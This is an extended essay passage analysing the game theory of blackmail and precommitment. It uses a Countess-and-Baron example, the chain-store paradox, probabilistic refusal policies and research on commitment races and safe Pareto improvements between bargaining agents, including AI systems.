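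How serious this problem is depends on how much punishment costs the Baron. If each exposure costs him 100, he saves 1,000 by sparing ten refusers he would otherwise have exposed. He loses 10 for each payer who successfully copies them, so sparing them is better unless more than a hundred of the thousand payers succeed. If each exposure cost him only 1, sparing all ten would save him 10, and two successful imitators would be enough to leave him worse off.

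Another commenter thought the discussion assumed blackmailers who were too clever. On this view, a standard prosecutor works like a short computer script that threatens a long list of charges, gives a reasonable deal to anyone who pleads guilty and seeks the harshest sentence for everyone else. Signals from the defendant don't affect it. Sandra Avery's prosecutor sounds rather like this. She got life for a crack cocaine offense after turning down a deal that would have meant ten years. When Human Rights Watch asked the prosecutor why he had used her earlier convictions to increase the sentence, he said "because it applied". His office's policy was to do so whenever the law allowed, with "room to negotiate" for defendants who pleaded guilty and cooperated.

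But a further reply argued that prosecutors follow the script because it works, or because their bosses, who care whether it works, reward them for following it. A rule of this kind did once change because of its consequences. According to Gleeson, the law of the 1950s automatically increased sentences for repeat drug offenders, and the results were so harsh that prosecutors became reluctant to charge some people at all. In 1970, at the Justice Department's request, Congress let prosecutors choose when to apply the increases.

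A few refusers can't burden prosecutors that much. If all defendants refused, the number of federal drug trials would rise about thirtyfold, and prosecutors would have to drop many cases. But each defendant would do better to take a deal while the others held out, so a joint refusal is hard to sustain. One commenter recalled an attempt to organise one in a single court district, but couldn't find out what happened to it. The prosecutor would respond to a joint refusal but not to one defendant's, so a defendant who decides alone has to treat him as unresponsive, even if he is perfectly sensible.

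### How many unresponsive blackmailers it takes

The Countess must therefore allow for some blackmailers whom her refusal won't deter. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who get the chance to blackmail her are unresponsive, including those who do it for an audience. The rest are selective and can tell what she will do. She can choose among three policies.

If she always pays, all blackmailers threaten her, and she loses 10 per encounter. If she never pays, the selective blackmailers stay away and the unresponsive ones expose her, so she loses 100*q* on average. If she pays only the unresponsive ones, the selective ones still stay away, and she loses 10*q* on average.

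| Share unresponsive (*q*) | Always pay | Never pay | Pay only the unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 40% | 10 | 40 | 4 |

Never paying beats always paying only if *q* is below one in ten, meaning that more than nine in ten blackmailers leave known refusers alone. In the 2010 exchange, the defender of the exception said that "most" normal blackmailers do so. That could be true with *q* at 40%, but flat refusal would then cost the Countess four times as much as paying everyone. "Most" is enough only if she can identify the others and pay them. If nearly all blackmailers are unresponsive, as the objector seems to have thought, the exception costs her almost 10, only slightly less than always paying.

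The one-in-ten threshold is the demand divided by the harm, so it rises with the demand. If blackmailers ask for 50, flat refusal is better than paying as long as fewer than half of them are unresponsive. If they ask for 1, it is better only if fewer than one in a hundred are. Flat refusal is therefore hardest to justify on these grounds when the demand is small and the threatened harm is large.

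Paying can also cost more than the sum demanded because it encourages others to try, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out. If paying one demand of 10 brought the Countess two more, and paying those brought no others, always paying would cost her 30 per original encounter. Flat refusal would then be better as long as *q* was below 30%.

The target can't easily estimate *q* from her own experience. If she is a known refuser, only unresponsive blackmailers threaten her, since the others stay away. She might conclude that refusing never works, even if it prevents nine threats out of ten. If she always pays, she gets threats from both kinds and can't tell which blackmailers would have stayed away had she been known to refuse.

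### Paying only the unresponsive

She loses least under the third policy in every row of the table, but the table treats *q* as fixed, and the policy gives selective blackmailers a reason to make themselves unresponsive. If all of them do, she is back to losing 10 per encounter. If *q* starts at 1%, she loses 1 per encounter under flat refusal, and she loses more than that under the third policy once more than one in eleven of the selective blackmailers have made themselves unresponsive in order to collect.

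The clause about blackmailers who were "never deliberately modified" is meant to remove this temptation, because the Countess refuses anyone who changed himself to get her money. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* made the same point about a Baron who considers rewriting his own program: he will choose not to, because he will know that a wise Countess won't pay him if he does. This assumes that he cannot gain by committing before she does, which is a separate dispute.

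The word "deliberately" leaves a gap in the Countess's exception, because selection can favor unresponsive blackmailers without anyone intending it. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes photographers who sell compromising pictures back to the couples in them. Perhaps none of them chooses to work near meeting places to catch lovers, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit and change jobs, so only those who happen to work there remain. Armstrong used the example to show how hard it is to settle the default, but the same process can happen among blackmailers. If the Countess and others like her pay only naturally unresponsive men, hot-tempered blackmailers can make a living and calculating ones give up. The clause permits every payment because nobody has been modified, yet *q* rises. If it rises from 5% to 50%, she loses an average of 5 per encounter under the exception, as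 much as she would have lost by flat refusal at the start. Flat refusal would also have discouraged the hot-tempered blackmailers, at least those who can learn from a loss of 100.

To close the gap, she would have to ask whether payments like hers keep such blackmailers in business. She can't answer that by examining one blackmailer, because the question is about the whole trade.

The clause is also hard to apply to people who work under rules. Avery's prosecutor, who offered ten years instead of life, was following a policy his office had set, presumably because it produced guilty pleas. Under the short version of the clause, his office deliberately made him unresponsive, so a defendant should refuse him. Under the longer version, which excludes only those who became unresponsive because of the exception, she should probably take the deal, because nearly all defendants give in and the office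 would have adopted its policy anyway.

Even with a well-worded clause, the Countess has to find out whether the blackmailer would have threatened her if he had been sure that she wouldn't pay. She can't treat the threat itself as proof that he would have, because then she would pay everyone who threatened her, and the selective blackmailers would come back. She needs other evidence, such as a long record of rages that did him serious harm and gained him nothing.

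She also has to know his past. Transparency shows her his current policy, but not how he came to have it. Two commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* argued about a version of this problem. One thought that only the Baron's original program mattered, and that anything he revealed should count as evidence about it. The other replied that the Baron could destroy every copy of the original. The first conceded that reconstructing the past might be infeasible in practice.

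She may not need to be very good at it, though. A selective Baron who pretends to be naturally unresponsive still loses 100 whenever she sees through him, so he needs to fool her more than 91% of the time. If she catches one impostor in ten, and he knows it, he does better not to pretend. She can also make some mistakes in the other direction. If *q* is 5% and she wrongly refuses half of the genuinely unresponsive men, she loses 2.75 per encounter, compared with 5 if she always refused.

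These margins depend on how much the impostor stands to lose. If he would lose only 1 by exposing his target, she has to catch more than 90% of impostors to deter him. A bluffer, who only has to act angry, is even harder to deter.

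## The case that neither side can claim the first commitment

The Countess and the Baron each do best if the other adapts. Her refusal protects her only if he adjusts his plans to it. But he could bind himself to the threat and ignore her vow, hoping that she will give in because she would rather pay 10 than lose 100.

In the table below, a Baron who adapts threatens the Countess only if he expects her to pay, and a Countess who adapts pays if she expects him to carry out the threat.

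| Payoffs (Baron, Countess) | She adapts | She refuses whatever he does |
|---|---|---|
| He adapts | Unsettled: (10, −10) or (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| He threatens whatever she does | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) |

If both adapt, the payoffs don't determine what happens. He might threaten her because she will pay, and she might pay because he will carry out the threat. Or he might expect her to refuse and make no threat. If neither adapts, he exposes her and they both lose 100.

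The Baron should bind himself only if he is at least 91% sure that the Countess will adapt, for the same reason that he needs a 91% chance of payment from any target. The Countess could always pay and lose 10, so she should bind herself to refuse only if she is more than 90% sure that he will adapt. The two thresholds are nearly the same, and both people can meet theirs at once. If she has met only timid blackmailers and he has met only frightened women, they may both commit, each wrongly expecting the other to adapt.

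### Whether a commitment has a date

A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* thought that "who precommits first wins." Once the Baron has bound himself, a vow from the Countess is worthless, because she knows he will carry out the threat anyway. Her vow helps only if he hears of it before he makes the threat.

A participant in another online discussion imagined a new mayor with secrets who undergoes unbreakable hypnosis on camera so that he can never give in to blackmail. Soon every new mayor does the same. Then, on election night, a crime boss sends the winner a video of his own hypnosis, which compels him to blackmail the mayor whether or not the mayor is hypnotized. Being hypnotized would then guarantee a disaster, so the mayor does better to skip it and pay. The boss wins by committing first, but only because the mayor watches the video before his own session.

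Another commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* replied that neither side commits first, because a policy is a fact about an agent, like the code of a program, which the agent can only discover or announce. On this view, the Countess needn't have thought about blackmail before the Baron's letter arrives. A third commenter turned this into a rule that an agent who wishes it could go back and commit itself to some action should take that action now. A Baron who can tell that the Countess follows this rule gains nothing by binding himself early.

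People do change their minds and sometimes bind themselves. The most useful suggestion for their case came from someone who wanted to keep the word "first". On this view, one party commits first if it gets the other to learn of its commitment before the other has committed. The earlier commitment has no special power, but learning of it tempts the other party to make an exception just this once.

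Ignoring who committed first doesn't end the conflict, though, because the Baron can also act as though he had always been committed. One commenter foresaw a "precommitment arms race". The Countess vows to reveal the affair herself if he blackmails her. He vows to blackmail her no matter what. They go on like this until one of them gives way or they make each other miserable.

### Reasoning as if one moved first

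The philosopher Allan Gibbard described the underlying mistake long before this exchange, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992). He discussed a rule under which a player judges each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent correctly foresaw it, and he considered the rule silly for players who choose at the same time. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, drivers who both follow the rule go straight on and crash.

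Gibbard thought the rule was tempting because the sentence "if I do this, he will expect it" has two meanings. He illustrated them with a man who is good at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67. The man will get his money only if he marks the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Before adding the prizes up, he can reasonably believe that if he is going to mark $130, then $130 is correct. But the fact that $130 is more than $125 gives him no reason to mark it, because his answer is evidence of the total and doesn't affect it.

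Armstrong's Baron follows the rule that Gibbard called silly, since he assumes that the Countess would correctly see whichever tactic he considered. His assumption is justified in the version with programs, because her program does work out his tactic and respond to it. A Countess who thinks "if I were to refuse, he would leave me alone" is equally justified if the Baron reads her policy and responds to it. If they choose without seeing each other's policies, both are doing the equivalent of marking $130.

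### Blackmailers who ignore the answer

In an online discussion, one participant suggested refusing only those blackmailers who can model you accurately, then noticed that blackmailers could respond by ignoring the chance of payment when deciding whether to make a threat. If targets knew this, refusing would no longer keep anyone away. The participant compared such blackmailers to poison arrow frogs, which presumably give up something to produce a poison that only hurts animals that eat them.

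This strategy is expensive for someone in the Baron's position. Suppose he threatens a hundred women on principle and twenty refuse. He collects 800 from the payers and loses 2,000 by exposing the refusers. But the refusers also lose 2,000 in total, and if enough of them give in, the strategy becomes profitable. The outcome depends on which side can bear its losses for longer.

### Commitment races

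Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what happens when everyone understands the advantage of committing first. His agents care only about the expected consequences of their choices, not about how their options came about. He called them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will themselves give in to any credible threat. Here too, an agent commits first if it commits before it learns what the others have committed to, regardless of who acts earlier by the clock.

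An agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it knows little. Kokotajlo gave the example of two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution is a standard way of dividing gains that maximises the product of what the two sides gain. The other system uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, and each sees the other as a bully that it must fight.

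Kokotajlo also mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He implied that it was lucky she couldn't commit to carrying out the threat. He had once resolved to always follow the policy that would have been best to choose in advance, and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself either.

### Why conditional policies leave the problem in place

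A more careful agent could avoid the rash commitments Kokotajlo describes by adopting a conditional policy, which specifies a response to whatever the agent later learns. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that this solves only part of the problem. It helps an agent that would otherwise have committed before thinking of some reasonable compromise, but it doesn't help with what the other side has committed to demand, which is the one fact the agent has a reason to ignore.

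Suppose the Countess's policy takes account of everything about the Baron except his commitment to threaten her, because responding to that would make her easy to exploit. For the same reason, the Baron's policy takes account of everything about her except her commitment to refuse. Both policies are conditional and well considered, but neither depends on the other side's commitment. DiGiovanni compared this to a game of chicken in which both drivers choose at once. Each has reason to drive straight if he expects the other to swerve, and they may start with different beliefs about how likely that is.

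He was replying mainly to people who thought an agent could just commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. This works, he wrote, if nearly everyone adopts the same policy, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. He saw no good reason to rely on either condition. You aren't choosing your policy in response to the other side's, so you can't be sure they will choose theirs in response to yours.

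A commenter objected that an agent might see, from the other's code, that a high demand would fail. DiGiovanni accepted that this could happen, but replied that the reasoning "can just be turned on its head", because the other agent may have committed to the high demand and be waiting for *you* to notice. This seems right, and it undermines any argument that a known refuser is safe merely because she is committed, but it doesn't show that blackmailers will threaten her. DiGiovanni expected aggressive demands to be less common than fair ones, because they are riskier, and thought that smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

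### What could favour one side

Some of the suggested advantages belong to the target. Targets can cooperate, for instance by all refusing, which makes indiscriminate threats unprofitable. In a later exchange of comments, Kokotajlo added that real agents rarely start out as the cowards of his model. Most have acquired some resistance to bullies through evolution, culture and history, so a bully wastes resources on fights, and others may unite against him. His opponent conceded that only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would be likely to commit to hurting people regardless.

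Other circumstances favour the blackmailer. Kokotajlo's original post mentions victims who can't retaliate, and stakes so high that a reputation for giving in matters less than surviving the present threat. The blackmailer also benefits when carrying out the threat would do him little harm. In the discussion of the hypnotised mayor, the crime boss gains 20 if the mayor pays and loses only 1 if the mayor refuses, while the mayor loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. The boss should bind himself if he sees even a 5% chance that the mayor will pay, but the mayor has to be 90% sure that the boss will back down before binding himself to refuse.

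Each of these considerations favours different sides in different cases. With Armstrong's numbers, adapting means the Baron forgoes 10 or the Countess loses 10, so the payoffs hardly favour either of them. A Countess whose friends are all known to refuse has the better position, while a servant who has her letters and no reputation to lose is in a better position than the Baron.

### Giving in most of the time

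Mikhail Samin suggested in 2024 that a target can give in with a probability just low enough to make threatening her unprofitable, rather than always paying or always refusing. He took the idea from Yudkowsky's online fiction, in which children learn it by dividing sweets.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose you think $5 each is fair and someone offers you $4. If you accept slightly less than five times in six, the proposer gets $6 each time you accept but averages slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to offer an even split. You still get $4 most of the time, whereas a player who rejects every unfair offer gets nothing from this one.

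In Samin's version of chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each a fair result of 2. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 in a crash. Samin proposes that the other driver swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85 on average, which is less than the coin toss would give. The other driver crashes 3% of the time, rather than every time, as would happen if they never swerved.

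The Countess considers it fair for the Baron to leave her alone and get 0. He breaks even on a threat if she pays with probability 10/11, so if she pays slightly less often than that, he expects a small loss from threatening her. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 10 in most cases and 100 in about one case in eleven, for an average of about 18. That is much better than the 100 she would lose by always refusing. In practice she might pay 90% of the time, in which case a threat loses the Baron 1 and the Countess 19 on average.

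This changes how many unresponsive blackmailers she can meet before refusing leaves her worse off than paying. The table again assumes that selective blackmailers know her policy and stay away if they wouldn't gain by threatening her.

| Share unresponsive | Always pay | Never pay | Pay just under 10/11 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 10 | 40 | 7.3 |
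| 60% | 10 | 60 | 10.9 |

Flat refusal beats constant payment only while the share of unresponsive blackmailers is below 10%, but Samin's policy beats it up to about 55%. She loses more under her policy than she would by paying only the unresponsive, which would lose her 4 at a share of 40%, but she doesn't have to find out who is unresponsive or how he became so. A selective Baron also has no reason to make himself unresponsive, since she would treat him the same way and he would still lose on average.

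The policy helps much less if the blackmailer has little to lose. If the Baron would lose only 1 from exposure, the Countess can't pay more than about 9% of the time without making the threat worthwhile. She then loses about 92 on average when he threatens her, nearly as much as if she always refused. She also has to estimate his losses correctly. If she pays 90% of the time because she thinks he would lose 100, but he would really lose only 50, he gains 4 on average by threatening her. Samin advised refusing outright if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs.

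The Baron can gamble too. If he exposes refusers only 20% of the time, the Countess has to cut her chance of paying to just under two thirds. Her average loss when threatened still falls from 18 to about 13, because each refusal is less likely to lead to exposure.

### Boulders

Samin applied his policy even to a "stone" with "Threat" written on it, meaning a player whose behaviour doesn't depend on yours. He argued that ignoring what is inside the stone gets fewer stones thrown at you. A commenter objected that you swerve if a boulder rolls towards your car. You would also swerve for an animal too stupid to predict you. But swerving for boulders gives other agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders.

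Samin replied that what matters is whether swerving leads to more boulders. You swerve for a natural rockfall because nobody sent it and your swerving won't cause another. If someone turned himself into a boulder because he expected people to swerve, you don't swerve, even if he never thought about you in particular. If you can't tell which kind of boulder you are facing, you can refuse to swerve some of the time.

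This reply saves the driver from an absurd collision, but the Countess must again work out how the blackmailer came to be unresponsive, which is what made her exception for irrational blackmailers hard to apply. If she mistakes a naturally unresponsive man for a calculating one and pays him just under 10/11 of the time, she loses about 8 more on average than if she always paid him. If she mistakes calculating men for naturally unresponsive ones and always pays them, more of them will come. The loss from the first mistake is small enough that she may do best to use the same odds for everybody.

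Another commenter pointed out that an agent needn't become a boulder if it can send one. Companies do this when they give customer service staff no authority to settle a complaint. Someone else answered that the relevant opponent is whoever sent the boulder and stands to gain from it. That answer covers the calculating Baron who hires a hot-tempered man to make his threats. The hired man's temper is irrelevant if the Countess refuses often enough that the Baron loses by hiring him.

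A blackmailer might try to hide where the boulder came from. In a 2025 discussion, a commenter argued that this stops working if enough blackmailers do it, because targets learn that most boulders come from blackmailers and start to refuse them all. The disguise can still work until targets learn this, and a target who refuses every boulder will be hit by the natural ones.

### Disagreement over what is fair

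Samin's policy requires a view of what is fair, and the two sides may not share it. In the ultimatum game, if a proposer sincerely believes he deserves $6, the responder rejects his offer about one time in six. If he believes he deserves $9, the responder accepts the remaining $1 slightly less than five times in nine, so the deal fails about 45% of the time even though neither player has tried to exploit the other.

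The same problem takes a more awkward form in blackmail. The Countess thinks the fair payment to the Baron is nothing, but suppose he thinks 5 is fair for his years of discretion and sees her refusals as an attempt to cheat him. He can then adopt a rule like hers and expose her just often enough that she gains nothing by refusing. Each then punishes the other for being unfair, and neither sees a reason to stop.

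A commenter asked whether people should revise their idea of fairness if others often reject it. Revising it might make them exploitable again, since a stubborn opponent could gradually train them to accept less. But the commenter thought that never revising it could lead to losses in complicated real disputes that are almost as bad as those from never giving in. Samin answered that adults dealing with true strangers probably shouldn't revise it, and certainly not towards a lopsided division. That protects them from exploitation but doesn't reduce the losses.

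*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a way to keep such losses small. Two players each commit to a share of a pie, and to a rule that punishes a slight excess slightly, without looking at the other's commitment. If both claim 51%, the punishments leave each with 47%. The post argues that neither player needs to hurry, because the only real deadline is the moment a player looks at what the other has done.

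Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. A player could add an apparently harmless exception, giving way to anyone who had become a boulder without knowing about the exception. This attracts no extra boulders, but anyone who binds himself without knowing that it pays will then win, and the race may start again. The exception is nearly the same as the Countess's of 2010, though reached by a different route. The author still thought the rule might keep a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster, but no longer thought it removed the race.

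### Making a clash less costly

Recent work has moved away from deciding who should give way. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, described two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may commit before either finds out. The Center wants to reduce the damage when this happens through what it calls safe Pareto improvements, changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

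*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would want to adopt such a change. A summary of the paper, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, says that agents who are transparent enough to each other can guarantee that each does at least as well as under the deal it likes least.

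For the Countess and the Baron, this would replace exposure with something like a payment of 10 to a charity that neither cares about. If he has committed to threaten and she has committed to refuse, she pays the charity and he keeps quiet. She is no worse off than if she had given in to him, and he is no worse off than if he had left her alone. They avoid losing 100 each without having to agree on who committed first.

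But the Baron now loses nothing when she refuses, so he has reason to threaten anyone who might pay. The Countess should accept the arrangement only if he will threaten her in exactly the cases where he would have without it. DiGiovanni pointed out in 2023 that it is hard to verify how someone would have behaved in a situation that never arose. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) studied several settings, including one where players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default. They found efficient methods for identifying safe improvements in some cases and showed that the problem is computationally hard in others.

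The 2024 result also assumes that the agents commit independently, so neither can gain by announcing first. The Center reports that the core argument seems to hold without this assumption, but the work is unpublished and its researchers have not yet checked it.

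## Whether a blackmailer can know that a target will refuse

A Countess who has bound herself to refuse is safe only if the Baron can tell, but he doesn't have to be certain. With Armstrong's numbers, he leaves her alone once he thinks the chance of a refusal is above one in eleven, or about 9.1%. If he starts out believing that 5% of women would refuse, a clue that is twice as common among refusers as among payers raises his estimate to about 9.5%, which is enough to deter him.

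A servant who would lose only 1 by exposing her is much harder to deter. He threatens anyone with a better than 9% chance of paying, so only a clue about 190 times as common among refusers as among payers would stop him. The servant may therefore threaten a woman whom the Baron leaves alone as a known refuser.

### Reading the policy itself

The best evidence that a target will refuse would be the target's policy itself. Armstrong's model agents have this evidence because they exchange source code. In the comments on *The Blackmail Equation*, the person who saw a policy as a fixed fact about an agent added that an agent able to hand over its code can even show what it would do in situations that never arise. Another commenter replied that signals affect what people believe and can therefore mislead them, whereas a commitment is a decision the agent will actually stick to. The Countess needs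 both a signal and a commitment, because handing over her code protects her only if the Baron is sure that the same code will be running when his letter arrives.

Armstrong also mentioned a puzzle that he left out of the model. Some predictions are true only because someone made them. Suppose the Countess would do whatever the Baron predicted, whether that was paying or refusing. Either prediction would be correct, so reading her code doesn't tell him which to make.

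People can't hand over their source code, but they can make arrangements that others can inspect. The Countess might put her fortune into a trust whose trustees are forbidden to pay blackmailers, and let the Baron read the deed. Then he only has to judge whether she could raise the money elsewhere, which is easier than judging her character. A government that publicly rules out paying ransoms is trying to do something similar.

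### Why a record might prove nothing

The economist Reinhard Selten found a simple game in which past refusals are no reason to expect another, even though most people would expect a woman who has refused five blackmailers to refuse the sixth. This problem is now called the chain-store paradox. Kreps and Wilson (1982) explain the paradox in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and then offer a solution.

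A chain store faces a possible rival in each of several markets, one after another. If a rival enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Sharing is better for the store in that market, so a price war makes sense only as a warning to later rivals. In the last market there are no later rivals, so the store will share it, whatever it did before. A price war in the second-last market therefore can't deter the last rival, and the store has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first, so every rival enters and the store never fights.

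The same argument applies to the Countess, with blackmailers in place of the rivals and refusal in place of the price war. Suppose there are twenty blackmailers, each with a different secret that he has bound himself to reveal if she refuses. She pays the twentieth because there are no later blackmailers to deter. The nineteenth can work this out, so she has no reason to refuse him either. The same reasoning extends back to the first, so she pays all twenty and loses 200.

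Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how odd this is. Even if the store has fought every rival so far, the next one still expects it to share the market. Likewise, a twentieth blackmailer who had watched the Countess refuse nineteen times would still be sure that she was about to pay.

### A small chance of meeting a natural refuser

Both 1982 papers solve the paradox by adding a little doubt. Kreps and Wilson suppose that rivals think there is a small chance that this store would gain by fighting. The equivalent in blackmail is a natural refuser, a woman who would rather be exposed than pay.

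A single payment now proves that the Countess isn't a natural refuser, and every later blackmailer will threaten her. Even if she would prefer to pay, she therefore has a reason to refuse, because refusing leaves later blackmailers unsure whether she is a natural refuser. If enough blackmailers are still to come, she will certainly refuse. The next blackmailer can't tell whether she is a natural refuser, but he stays away because he knows she will refuse him either way.

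In Kreps and Wilson's example, a rival stays out if he thinks a fight is more likely than not. If rivals think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes fighting, that is enough to keep them out as long as more than ten markets remain.

Such a small suspicion can have this effect because a refusal is strong evidence. The Baron makes a threat only if he thinks the chance of refusal is at most one in eleven, whereas a natural refuser is certain to refuse. If the Countess refuses, the chance that she is a natural refuser therefore rises at least elevenfold by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If that chance began at 0.1%, it is at least 1.1% after one refusal and 12.1% after two. Since 12.1% is more than one in eleven, nobody threatens her a third time.

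In Milgrom and Roberts's model, by contrast, rivals suspect that the store may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting, instead of weighing up each case. Milgrom and Roberts derive a limit on how many rivals will ever challenge a store that always fights. In their example, the boldest rival challenges the store if he thinks the chance of a fight is at most one in four. The last column of the table applies their formula for the limit to blackmailers with the Baron's payoffs.

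| Initial chance that the target always refuses | Most challenges in their example | Most threats from men like the Baron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 4 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 9 | 5 |
| 1 in a billion | 14 | 8 |

The limit is the same whether she will meet twenty blackmailers or two thousand.

The doubt can also be about what other blackmailers know. In another example, Milgrom and Roberts describe a rival who stays out even though he knows for certain that the store dislikes fighting. The store doesn't know whether the next rival knows this too, so it would fight the first one to hide its dislike of fighting. Similarly, a Baron who has learned from the Countess's diary that she would rather pay may still have to leave her alone if she thinks other blackmailers haven't read it.

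### Nine threats to break even

A woman who would rather pay has to take a large loss to build this reputation. If a committed blackmailer threatens her, she loses 100 by refusing, which is 90 more than the 10 she loses by paying. Each later threat that her refusal prevents saves her 10, so it has to prevent nine for her to break even and ten for her to come out ahead.

Kreps and Wilson's main case makes a much more favourable assumption, that keeping one rival out is worth more to the store than a price war costs it. The Countess would meet this condition only if blackmailers demanded more than 50, because preventing one threat would then make up for one refusal. At a demand of 25, each refusal would have to prevent three threats to make up for itself.

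In a remark on their main result, Kreps and Wilson say that the reputation still works when each prevented challenge is worth less, provided that enough encounters remain. The end of the game becomes more complicated. If the Countess would rather pay, she can't make up what she loses by refusing when fewer than nine threats lie ahead, so she will pay any of the last nine blackmailers who threatens her. They know this, and they will threaten her unless they think there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that she is a natural refuser.

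The Countess also has to care about future savings almost as much as present ones. Both papers use a discount factor, which measures how much a gain at the next encounter is worth compared with the same gain now. Hers has to be above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, an endless series of prevented threats is worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...), or 90, which just covers the cost of one refusal. If a potential blackmailer turns up every year, she may well be patient enough. If one turns up every ten years and she discounts the future at 5% a year, the next saving is worth only 61% of a present one, so she should pay.

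Milgrom and Roberts's version of this condition allows for rivals who enter even when they are sure of a fight, so it also covers unresponsive blackmailers. If 5% of the people the target meets are unresponsive, her discount factor must be above about 0.95 to meet the condition. If 10% are, no amount of patience is enough. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a reputation is more valuable the more often its owner can use it. A bank or a famous actor might expect ten more attempts at extortion, but few private people would.

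### What later blackmailers can see

The 1982 models also assume that every rival sees what happened to the earlier ones. A price war is public, but a payment to a blackmailer is usually secret. If the Countess pays, later blackmailers may not find out, so she risks less of her reputation than the store does by sharing a market. If she refuses, everyone hears about the scandal, but they may not hear that she turned down a demand, and may think that the Baron couldn't keep a secret.

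Besides, the blackmailer can reveal the affair only once. Afterwards nobody can threaten the target with it, so a reputation for refusing helps her only if she has something else to hide. If she doesn't, she can't get back the 90 she lost by refusing.

A blackmailer will certainly know whether his own target paid him. Kreps and Wilson find that a firm's reputation for fighting rivals works the same way if a single rival keeps getting new chances to enter the market. A blackmailer with several letters can release one each time the target refuses and come back with another, so she may need a reputation for refusing with him even if nobody else is watching.

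The Baron may want a reputation with the Countess too. Kreps and Wilson's second model covers this case, in which each side suspects that the other might never give in. In each round, each side has a small chance of giving up. They solve a version in which the two sides meet very often for small stakes. With payoffs in the Countess's and the Baron's proportions, whichever of them seems more likely to be incapable of giving in has the advantage, with a slight bias towards her. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that she will never pay, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that he will never stop, he gives up at the start about 85% of the time. He gains the advantage only if she thinks the chance that he will never stop is about 7% or more.

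A record is also a poor way to show a policy of refusing only occasionally. In these models, one payment permanently destroys the reputation. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation easy to destroy, and that this makes reputation more powerful. Samin's target, who pays just under 10/11 of the time, would soon look like an ordinary payer. A blackmailer would need thousands of cases to distinguish her from a woman who pays 92% of the time and is therefore worth threatening.

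### People who pose as refusers

If a woman who would rather pay builds a reputation by actually refusing, the blackmailer is right to expect a refusal and has no reason to object that she isn't genuine. Imitation is a bigger problem for him if people can pass as refusers without refusing anyone.

Suppose that anyone can say "I never pay" without penalty, and that everyone says it. The Baron learns nothing from it, so he has to treat all the women alike, as he did with the hundred whose letters he held. If real refusers are rare, he threatens everyone, including them. If they are common enough to deter him, he also leaves alone the women who would have paid.

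A costly sign would be harder to copy. With one blackmailer about, a payer would spend up to 10 to avoid him, while a woman already certain to refuse would spend up to 100, so only she would buy a sign that costs 20. But the sign costs twice as much as paying the Baron, so nobody should become a refuser to save money if she then has to buy it. Someone who wants to save money by becoming a refuser needs a sign that is cheap for a real refuser and expensive for anyone else.

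A deliberate commitment may not provide one. Milgrom and Roberts had suggested that rivals might fear a fight because the store could have bound itself to fighting. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) asked whether a store would choose to do this. In their model, there is a small chance that the store can bind itself to a plan for every market. Rivals see the plan it announces, apart from a small chance of misunderstanding. A store that can't bind itself can make the same announcement for free.

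They answer that the commitment becomes useless. Suppose a store that can bind itself plans at least one fight, and consider the last market where it would fight. A store that can't bind itself will have copied the plan up to that point, but it won't fight in this market, because doing so would deter no later rival. Since both kinds of store have acted the same way so far, the rival still thinks it unlikely that this one is bound, so he enters. A store that can bind itself would therefore do better to leave this fight out of its plan. The same argument removes any other fight, so every rival enters and the paradox returns.

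This is a problem for a Countess who takes a vow *because* it will deter blackmailers. They will expect the same vow from women who can't keep it. And if they work out that even a woman who could bind herself wouldn't gain by planning to refuse, they will dismiss any report of such a plan as a misunderstanding. The result depends on Adolph and Wolfstetter's decision to exclude commitments to act at random. They note that in a simpler model with such commitments, committing keeps its value in one of the possible outcomes. Their argument also doesn't apply to a natural refuser, who never chose a plan and would refuse even the last blackmailer.

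### Pride and temper

Strong pride could make someone a natural refuser. If the humiliation of giving in felt to the Countess like a further loss of more than 90, she would prefer exposure. She would refuse even if no other blackmailer ever heard about it, so the reasoning behind the chain-store paradox doesn't apply to her. The Baron only has to notice her pride to predict that she will refuse.

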